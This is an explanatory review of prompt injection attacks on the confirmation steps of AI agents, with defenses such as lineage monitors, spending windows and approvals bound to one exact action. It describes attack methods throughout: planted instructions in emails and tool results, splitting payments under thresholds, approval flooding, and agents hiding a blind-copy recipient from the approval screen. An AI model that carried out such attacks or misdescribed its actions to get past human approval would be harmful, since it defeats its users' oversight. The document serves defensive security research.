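# Prompt injection against the confirmation steps of AI agents

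## What is a confirmation step, and why do prompt injections target it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a person's behalf, such as by sending email, paying invoices, deleting files or publishing pages. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents have a confirmation step, where they pause and ask the user to approve or reject the action. Agents also often read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. A stranger can include instructions in this text that the agent follows even though its user never gave them, which is called a prompt injection. A confirmation step should catch the resulting action, but whether it does depends on the software that presents the request and the user who answers it, and attackers can target both.

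### One task from start to finish

A user types "Read today's mail and answer Anna about Thursday" to an assistant with access to a mailbox. The software around the model passes this sentence to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. The model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The first call names the mail-reading tool and today's date. The software runs it and adds the fetched messages to the text the model works from. The model then writes a second call, to the sending tool, with Anna's address, a subject line and a reply.

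The reply has not been sent yet. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design paper on software for running agents, recommends treating whatever a model outputs as a proposal that the software must check before anything runs. The check applies a policy, which is a machine-checked rule stating which tool calls may run, with which data and for which recipients. A simple policy might let the assistant read any message and write to people in the address book, but require the user's approval before it writes to anyone else. Suppose Anna is writing from a new address that isn't in the address book. The software shows the user the recipient and the reply, the user presses yes, and the call runs and sends the reply.

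Security engineers have long called this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor, meaning a small trusted mechanism that must authorise every action before it happens. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) applies the idea to agents, with the model as the part that is not trusted. The mechanism has to be small because people can only vouch for code they can inspect in full, and it has to cover every action because an attacker could use any unchecked path to bypass it. A confirmation step adds a person to make the decisions that a rule cannot settle.

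The pieces often come from different makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under MCP, the application the user works in, called the host, runs the model and forwards its tool calls to a separate server, which carries them out. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) explains that either side can ask the user to confirm a call. The host can ask before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question back for the host to display, if the host supports that. The MCP specification says that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require either side to enforce this.

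### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Suppose one of today's messages comes from an attacker. Anthropic describes a similar case in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the assistant also forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

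Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), distinguishes it from direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Confirmation steps do little to stop direct injection, because the attacker is the person who would be asked to confirm.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the fetched emails as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and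 the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

Developers mark the source of each part of the model's input, and they train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's and user's messages above anything a tool returns. But the model itself has to apply this ranking, so training makes it strongly inclined to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wallace and colleagues report that when OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, against a vending-machine agent in its office, GPT-Red got an item's price cut to 50 cents by sending a message with fabricated signs that it came from an administrator.

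An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in the content it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, an assistant that disregards it does its job badly.

In the mailbox example, the attacker has no right to read the user's mail, but the assistant does. The assistant is a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone with less authority misleads into misusing its own. An ordinary permission check doesn't help, because the assistant has permission to forward mail and the tool call doesn't show on whose behalf it is acting. The main reason to ask the user for confirmation is that only the user knows what they asked for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*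 (2026) sets the security expectation that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently or without safeguards. Attackers target the confirmation step because, once planted text has misled the model, the user's answer may be the only remaining safeguard. The attacker must then either keep the question from being asked or get the user to approve the action.

### What a yes depends on

A confirmation protects the user only if four things hold, and each of them can fail on its own.

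A confirmation step can protect the user only if the risky calls trigger it, and often none do. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits whose code Yao and colleagues traced, 32 have no approval step in their default setup. In their live test, the user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the returned list contained a planted instruction to delete another. On a server that marked its delete tool as destructive but relied on the host to ask for approval, all 180 injected deletions that the models attempted went through. (One of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never attempted any.) Some servers require a confirmation flag in the call, but the model can fill in that flag itself, and in most such attempts it did. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found runtime approval in 15 of 21 production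 systems, but they recorded whether a product offers approval at all, while Yao and colleagues recorded what a fresh installation does. Even when an approval rule is switched on, it may miss harm that the agent does in several small steps.

**Confirmation relies on the screen describing the call accurately.** *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the web page's only button, labelled as saving a draft, sends the money. If the confirmation software takes its wording from the button, it will ask the user whether to save a draft, and a careful user will say yes. The same problem arises when the wording comes from the agent, which may already be under the attacker's influence. The tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) include an approver who bases the decision on the agent's own text whenever the screen shows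 any.

A confirmation step depends on the person judging each request well. People who answer many requests pay less attention to each, a decline known as approval fatigue. According to Wang and colleagues, a single programming task can produce dozens of requests. An attacker can exploit this by approval flooding, making the agent ask again and again until one request gets through. Even a reviewer who never tires and independently catches nine bad requests in ten will let through at least one of 25 about 93% of the time. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, severe actions went through in 92.6% of cases when a tireless reviewer, helped only by tracking of untrusted content, faced a fully compromised model. The simulated reviewer is a formula with assumed values, so the figure shows the effect of repetition more than how people behave.

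**The approved call is the one that runs.** Suppose the user looks at a file called "report" and agrees to send it to Anna. If something replaces the file's contents before the sending tool opens it, the name and recipient still match what the user saw, but Anna receives a document nobody approved. An ordinary yes-or-no box does not guarantee that the executed action is exactly the approved one. That guarantee is called effect binding, a term in the title of *Approve What, Exactly?*

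### Will better-trained models make the question unnecessary?

If models stopped obeying planted text, users would need the confirmation step only to catch the agent's own mistakes. At the end of 2025 this seemed a distant prospect. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The results of 2026 are much better than that statement might suggest.

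Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play. In each round, the attacking model may alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files in another model's task. The attacker earns a reward if the other model follows the planted instructions, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new tricks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise kept out of that training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance for that model's successor on internal tests of indirect injection. It also reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which gives an attacker 15 tries per scenario. Attack success there fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports 1.0%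 for Claude Fable 5.1 on a version of the same benchmark.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. So developers can work on resistance, but they can't count on smarter models to be more resistant. The leading companies' figures also make the field look more resistant than it is. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models from several makers, an average of 19.6% of runs were compromised.

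How reassuring the low attack success rates are depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, and that attackers with 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's later card gives a figure of 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Attackers who adapt succeed far more often. The same card describes an automated attacker that trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then got 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40, and in 18 when Anthropic's injection detectors were on. Anthropic says these conditions are generous to the attacker, since a real one seldom knows the target so well and risks discovery with each attempt. The automated attacker succeeded against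 Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 of the same 40 scenarios, so the result does not show that all models must fail.

GPT-Red's own paper reports a similar gap. On the strongest attacks and the kinds of task that OpenAI held back from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, and the paper describes robustness as "far from solved". *TRACER* (2026) offers one explanation for why training may fail to carry over. When a model was trained against malicious follow-up messages, attacks in that form succeeded 18% of the time, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when they arrived as retrieved documents.

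Willison objects to judging defenses by the percentage of attacks they stop. He argues that in application security, stopping 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. About one benchmark attack in a thousand succeeds against Fable 5.1 on the first try. At that rate, a malicious email sent to a million inboxes would succeed in about a thousand of them. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a poor summary, but it is harder to accept for bank transfers.

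Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no amount of training can fully prevent these attacks. Whether an action is proper depends on circumstances such as who is asking and on what authority. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. An agent that cannot verify such claims will sometimes be fooled if it accepts them, and will sometimes refuse legitimate requests if it rejects them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed an authorisation. Two widely used injection detectors distinguished the emails in each pair about as well as chance. In another experiment, attacks that adapted the surrounding circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

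The argument seems right, but it leaves open how often such cases arise, and it applies to people too. A user may have no better idea than the assistant whether the department head approved a refund, and OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. But the user does have private knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that some requests are ambiguous because the prompt lacks the deciding information, and a better model cannot supply it. The case for asking the user is therefore much stronger when the answer depends on what the user meant than when it depends on spotting a fraud.

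OpenAI measured how much a confirmation policy helps by running its models in simulated offices full of ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, with and without written rules on when to pause for approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the benefit had therefore disappeared with the better model, although Astra's unauthorised transactions still fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The test covered mistakes in general, not planted text specifically. The model also decides for itself when to pause in this setup, so text that misleads it may also keep it from asking for approval.

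## Can a harmful action be split into steps that each pass without a warning?

A harmful action can be split this way if the software decides whether to ask the user by looking only at the pending tool call. Such a rule is a per-call gate, for example "ask before deleting a file" or "ask before paying more than 100 dollars". *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls these checks the dominant safeguard for agents. They catch harm visible in a single call but miss harm that comes from combining several calls.

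In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of harm local and cumulative violations. A local violation, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, is evident from the pending call and its arguments. A cumulative violation is evident only when the pending call is related to earlier steps or to the origin of its data.

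### The auditor's file

In Hossain and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. These lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The call looks normal because the agent may use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But it sends the auditor the raw invoice data that the user wanted to withhold.

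The attack exploits the assumption that a series of permitted steps is itself permitted. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, describes an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends an external message, with permission for each step. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a database tool and a tool that updates projects on GitHub. Each tool passes a security review because neither can both read sensitive records and send data outside, but an agent can do so by using one after the other.

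### Why a better per-call gate does not help

Suppose the user gives the agent the same invoice task on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the agent adds up the invoices and writes the totals to report.csv. On Tuesday it reads the vendor's note and writes the raw rows to report.csv instead. The final call has the same tool, file name and recipient on both days. A per-call gate's output depends only on the call, so it must be the same both times. If the gate doesn't show a confirmation prompt, the agent sends the raw rows without a warning. If it does, it also shows one for every legitimate report, and Tuesday's prompt is identical to the one the user rightly approved on Monday.

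More training or a larger model in the gate would not change this, because the deciding fact is missing from its input. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about automated workflows in companies. Its cases involve no attacker, and each component does its own job correctly.

If the gate opened the file, Monday's and Tuesday's calls would differ, and the gate might well detect hundreds of rows where there should be a few totals. This would be an improvement, and it shows that the argument depends on whether the file's contents count as part of the call. But a short list of amounts could be department totals or individual invoices, and sometimes only the source of the list shows which they are. Inspecting a single payment also can't show how much the agent has already spent that day.

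### Splitting by quantity

Harm that adds up, such as overspending, is easier to split because the attacker doesn't need to disguise anything. A spending threshold catches only large payments. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above 100 dollars, at a company with a daily spending limit of 250 dollars. The agent makes three purchases of 90 dollars. None of them needs approval, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit. *Approve What, Exactly?* calls this attack threshold splitting.

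The remedy is to keep a running total. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compare two kinds of rule. One denies any transfer over 10 credits, which the software can apply using only the request. The other denies a transfer if it would push the team's spending over the past 24 hours above the team's limit, which requires a trustworthy and current record of past spending.

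The approval gateway built for *Approve What, Exactly?* totals the agent's recent actions and spending. By default, it allows up to five actions and 200 dollars in 600 seconds, counting everything done for the user except reading. If the agent exceeds either limit, the gateway requests approval again, even if the user has given standing permission for similar actions. In scripted trials, splitting a payment succeeded every time without this window and never with it.

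A window limits how fast money can leave, but not the total. An hour contains six 600-second windows, so an attacker who stays within the limit can take 6 × 200 = 1,200 dollars an hour, or 28,800 dollars a day, without the user being asked to confirm anything. This is an upper bound, since the user's own purchases draw on the same allowance. If a second rule requires confirmation for single payments above, for example, 25 dollars, the limit of five actions reduces the most an attacker could take to 5 × 25 = 125 dollars per window, or 750 dollars an hour.

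How the software measures the window also matters. If the count restarts at fixed ten-minute marks, an agent can spend 200 dollars just before a mark and 200 just after it. An hour can overlap seven of these blocks, so the agent could spend 1,400 dollars in that time. A rolling window prevents this by always covering the last 600 seconds.

Another option is a counter that only the user can reset. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip strong authentication for online payments of up to 30 euros, but only while the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or, alternatively, number no more than five. Under the 100-euro test, a thief who cannot authenticate gets at most 130 euros (100 in earlier payments plus a last one of 30), however long the theft takes. The drawback is that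 honest customers must also authenticate at intervals, even when their purchases are ordinary.

### Keeping the total correct

A budget limits total use only if someone records past use. Otherwise, steps that each fit within the budget can together exceed it. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the main specification of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by agents, lets users who will be absent approve constraints in advance, such as a total budget. The agent then signs the individual purchases itself. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, whoever checks the budget must add the requested amount to the sum of earlier payments and update that sum after each approval.

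The user's signed authorisation cannot contain the running total of payments, because the payments come after the signature. When *Approve What, Exactly?* tested AP2's reference code, the budget limited total spending only if the developer stored past spending and supplied it at each check. Without that, two payments that were each below the budget both passed. A budget of 1,000 dollars would then in effect limit only each payment to 1,000 dollars.

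The software must also calculate the total for the right person or organisation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, points out that colluding agents can spread their actions over several identities while each one stays within its own rules. Kurady and colleagues note that aliases and multiple accounts cause the same problem, because the software then adds up the wrong payments.

Timing can also break a limit. In an example from Peng and Wu, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. If the software checks both requests before it carries out either, both pass and the team ends up at 11. A confirmation step lengthens the time between the check and the payment, and other payments may use up the budget while the user is deciding. The software can prevent this by checking again just before the action runs, or by reserving the amount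 when it asks the user. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks and reserves the amount in one uninterrupted step, so two requests cannot both use the same remaining money.

A check can also come too early within a single task. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that refers any customer with more than 250,000 dollars of past losses to a manager. The first document shows 210,000 dollars, so the customer passes the check. A later document adds 75,000, but the check doesn't run again on the new total of 285,000. The insurer only needs to apply its existing rule again to the final total, whereas the purchasing agent's company needs to start keeping a running total.

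Sometimes the automated steps produce the number that decides whether a person gets asked. In another of the paper's insurance examples, an application with three or more exceptions to the guidelines must go to a human. The system finds four, but later steps clear three of them, each on defensible grounds. That leaves one exception, so the application no longer has to go to a human. The paper's solution is to recount the exceptions from the original evidence. In a prompt injection, planted text could influence any of those judgements without changing the rule.

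Disclosed information can add up, just as money can. Pandey and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, 60 times on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 runs, although each individual disclosure was allowed. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made no measurable difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure reduced the failures to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

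### Tracking where data came from

A running total would not help with the auditor's file, because the problem there is where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks this origin, or lineage, in four steps.

1. **Event record.** Trusted software logs each tool call as it happens, with its actual arguments, the files and people involved, and the observed effects. It ignores the agent's own account of its work, which an attacker may have influenced.
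2. **Inherited ancestry.** The monitor links files and other items by relations such as "derived from" and "copied to". When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of every input the monitor observed. If *L* stands for an item's ancestry and the agent writes *z* from inputs *x* and *y*, then *L*(*z*) contains everything in *L*(*x*) and *L*(*y*).
3. **Projected effect.** Before a consequential call runs, the monitor combines the call with this history. "Send report.csv to the auditor" becomes "send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows".
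4. **Verdict.** The monitor compares the projected effect with the user's policy. It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete for this action, "violation" if the effect would break the policy, and "allowed" otherwise.

The ancestry rule is deliberately cautious, in that a file inherits the ancestry of an input even if the agent copied nothing from that input. This prevents sensitive origins from silently dropping out of the record. CaMeL and related designs similarly use labels that travel with the data. The order of the verdicts is also cautious, because the monitor never treats missing evidence as permission. In the version Hossain and colleagues tested, the software blocks a call on either "violation" or "unknown".

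Ancestry alone cannot show whether the agent followed the policy in the invoice case, because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows. Before the monitor can check for "summary totals only", someone must turn that phrase into a rule that states which transformations are acceptable. The record must also show whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

### How well the monitor works

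Hossain and colleagues wrote pairs of harmful and harmless tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and set aside 24 pairs for testing. They gave the monitor 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's policy. It flagged 107 of them (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. On 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It flagged a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40).

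In a later test, the monitor could block calls made by two small open models. Out of 120 malicious runs per model, the number in which an unsafe action went through fell from 52 to 6 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 with Qwen3-8B. Blocking slightly reduced the number of harmless runs completed, from 104 to 100 of 120 with Llama and from 110 to 106 with Qwen. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and didn't require another call to a language model.

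We can learn little about today's leading models from the 43.3% figure, because they follow planted text much less often. The monitor's detection rate may apply to them better, since it depends on recorded events and not on the agent's judgement, but a more capable agent could act in ways that the test tasks did not include. The 120 violating points also have limited variety, because they are five scripted variants of each of the 24 tasks.

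The full monitor caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's policy, it caught 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the user has forbidden.

The monitor did worse against a fixed set of attacks adapted to it, catching 60 of the 80. When some of the event data was missing, it caught 51, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks because the software blocks every "unknown". A lineage monitor therefore needs every tool to report what it does, but in real collections of tools from different makers, some may not. Kurady and colleagues add that if a step deletes evidence instead of marking it as set aside, no later check can recover it. The record may also leave out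 an agent's memory.

### What a complete record can still miss

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions in one run is not always enough. Pandey and colleagues prove this with an argument like the one about Monday and Tuesday, but for whole runs instead of single calls.

Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy block is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same block is a confidential interview, everything else is identical, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, and either offer is fine on its own. But if the choice of slot depends on the reason for the busy block, a recipient who knows the pattern can learn that reason from the offer.

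The rule the assistant breaks applies to pairs of runs. If two runs agree on everything the assistant may reveal, they must also agree on what it does reveal. A single run always satisfies this rule, because it agrees with itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs above. The monitor could instead block every offer made after the assistant has read the private reasons, but it would then stop many honest offers too.

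The paper also tested nine language models as judges of such runs. When they judged the steps of each run separately, eight never objected in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, objected in three, about as often as it did to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

It is not clear how often real agents leak information in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in any of 80 test episodes. A simple way to prevent it, when the task allows, is to give the assistant only the free and busy times, without the reasons.

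### Does it help to show people the history?

A user who sees only the pending call is in the same position as a per-call gate. Showing the user a summary of the earlier steps may not be enough either. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application that contains five facts an underwriter should know. Each stage summarises the file for the next, and only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter. The underwriter reads the file carefully and approves the application, but could not have found the other four facts because the summaries had left them out.

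Hossain and colleagues tested how people respond when an approval screen shows them more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the third but organises them around the consequence of the action. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact call, and states what the call would do given the earlier steps, for example "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Reviewers can open the events behind each statement. The screen does not indicate whether the action breaks the user's instruction.

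| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call and arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Exact call, user's instruction and full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger with the same facts as the log | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

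Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 24.2% with the ledger. Most of that drop came from giving people the facts at all, since the plain log reduced the figure to 32.5%. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts in a ledger may have made no further difference. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

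With either of the fuller screens, decisions took at least twice as long as with the short description, and average scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 44.3 for the log and 43.0 for the ledger. Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests. These drawbacks would matter more to someone who has to answer dozens of requests a day than to a volunteer who answers 12.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed to explain a chain that runs through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead. With only 30 decisions per screen, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

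Two features of the study may make its results look better than they would be in practice. Half of the requests were harmful, whereas a real user might see hundreds of harmless ones in a row and develop approval fatigue. The ledger's statements were also always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, but have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

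## Can an approval request misdescribe what it authorises?

An approval request can misdescribe what it authorises, because in many agents the model that proposes an action also writes the text that the user reads before approving it. The screens that Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers were always accurate, but a compromised agent's description of its own action may not be. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, contrasts such agents, in which the component under attack writes the summary, with a hardware wallet, a small device for authorising cryptocurrency payments. The wallet has its own screen, so malware on the owner's computer cannot alter the payment details shown there.

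An approval can go wrong in three ways. The display can be false or incomplete. The approval can fail to specify an exact action, so it also covers actions the user never considered. Or someone can change the action after the user approves it. Displaying the action accurately and preventing later changes solve different problems, so neither can replace the other.

### A true description with one recipient missing

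In the main example of *Approve What, Exactly?*, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. The compromised agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. It then describes the action by accurately giving the file name, the boss's address and the subject line, all of which match the user's request, but leaves out the blind copy. The attack exploits the assumption that a description mentions everything that matters.

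The researchers put this request to 15 current language models acting as model approvers, which allow or block tool calls in place of the user. Every model could see the user's original request. When the models judged the agent's description, all 15 approved the email. The researchers then replaced the description with a screen that trusted code had built from the tool call itself, a method known as trusted rendering. The screen's title listed both recipients, a note gave the number of recipients, and the agent's own text appeared at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted. All 15 models refused the email. One model had written "The action matches the user's request exactly" when it approved the description, but it refused the trusted screen because the blind copy went to "a recipient the user never requested".

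Even a more suspicious approver could have caught the attack only by seeing the second address, because nothing in the agent's description distinguished this email from an honest one.

Misleading text can also come from an MCP server, when it sends its own question for the host to display. In the researchers' test, a server used identical messages to request a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments ran after the host returned a yes. Under the MCP specification, servers are already supposed to handle sensitive requests on a separate web page, so the finding concerns the simpler form that appears inside the host. In the sample code for AP2, Google's payment protocol, two merchants can look identical to the user. The code ties each payment to the merchant's identifier, but the sample screen shows a name that the merchant chooses.

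### Approvals that fit more than one action

A user who types "yes" in a chat or enters a one-time code does not state which action the answer covers. Wang and colleagues found that three products, including ChatGPT Actions and the LangChain toolkit's approval function, ask about each tool call but tie the approval to the tool, not to the exact command. If an approval means only "the agent may use the email tool now", it covers an email to the user's boss and also an email to anyone else.

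An approval given in the agent's own chat has another weakness, because anyone who can write in that chat can supply it. The researchers compare this to typing a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page. The two secrets are meant to protect the account independently, but the thief gets both at once.

An approval can also last too long. If nothing marks it as used, the agent can present it again and make an approved $80 payment twice. A standing permission to "allow similar actions" can cover a new recipient if the software doesn't strictly define "similar".

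Even an approval for one precise action fails if the action can change afterwards. The researchers scripted four attacks that take effect after the user answers: swapped arguments, reused approvals, stretched permissions and swapped files. All four succeeded in every trial when the approval covered a whole run or session, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up (ASU), a design that ties each approval to one exact action.

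### Tying the answer to one exact action

ASU is a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. It holds the credentials for email, payments and other services, so consequential tool calls have to go through it. When its policy requires approval, the process has five steps.

1. The gateway rewrites the call as a canonical record, a standard form in which the same action always produces the same text. The record contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument, every recipient or other target, and the user and session. It leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway rejects any argument that the tool's definition does not list.
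2. The gateway computes a digest of the record, which works like a fingerprint of fixed length. If Δ is the record, the digest is *h* = SHA-256(Δ). Changing one character of Δ gives a different *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from Δ and sends it straight to the user's phone, without passing it through the agent. The title lists every recipient, invisible characters become visible, and two different records always produce two different screens.
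4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains *h*, the identifier of this request and a random number for one-time use. It signs with a passkey, a private key that the phone holds. The agent receives only the identifier.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored record. If the agent sends different arguments at this point, their digest does not equal *h* and the gateway refuses.

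With effect binding, for example, the agent cannot add a blind copy to an email to the boss after the user has approved it, because the new record would have a different digest.

Users can still give standing permission under this design. The gateway writes the permission itself, based on the action the user just approved, and includes a digest of the permission in the signed message. Amounts may vary up to a cap and free text up to a set length, but recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed. The permission also expires and allows only a limited number of uses.

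The cryptography is not new, and other designs already bind approvals in a similar way. The researchers also attacked Microsoft's published design for agent approvals, which rejected changed arguments and accepted each approval only once.

### The parallel with European payment rules

Online payments in Europe already follow a similar principle, called dynamic linking. The rule appears in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and must protect that information from tampering when it is displayed. The authentication code must be specific to both the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. A thief who captures the code for a 40-euro purchase from a bookshop therefore cannot use it to pay someone else.

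The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), permits one-time passwords and other cryptographic methods as alternatives to a signature, provided they meet the security requirements. An ordinary code that depends only on the time would not be enough, because it is not tied to the payment. When the researchers used such codes to approve agents' actions, swapping the arguments after approval succeeded every time. The EU is replacing the underlying payment law, and Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on the successor laws on 29 October 2026.

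Agents need a broader version of this rule. The amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment, but an email also has a subject, a body and perhaps extra recipients. In one of the paper's comparisons, a simulated approver with imperfect attention let through 20% of attacks when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed the whole call.

### What the formal proof covers

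The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. In the model, the agent is the attacker, which chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved that, for any number of sessions, an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that same action beforehand. This result depends on three assumptions.

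- The user decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey. Otherwise the agent could register its own passkey and approve its own calls.
- The page that displays the request is honest. The phone's signing component does not display what it signs, so a dishonest page could show one action and obtain a signature for another.

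Each hypothesis is necessary, because Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers removed one. (The paper's total of 53 checked statements includes these expected failures.) Other results need fewer hypotheses. The proof that each approval causes at most one execution needs none of the three, and the proof that an outsider can verify what the phone signed needs only the one about registration.

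The hypothesis about the user is the hardest to rely on, because it concerns how people behave. If the agent writes "send 5 to Alice" next to a request to pay 500 to the attacker, a user who reads only the agent's sentence may approve the request. The phone then correctly signs the payment of 500, so a valid signature proves which action was signed without proving that the user understood it.

### How much does an accurate screen help?

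The researchers measured the screen's effect by replaying 609 pairs of a normal task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They assumed that the agent was already compromised and requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's. The results therefore apply only to the approval step, not to how often planted text takes over a real agent.

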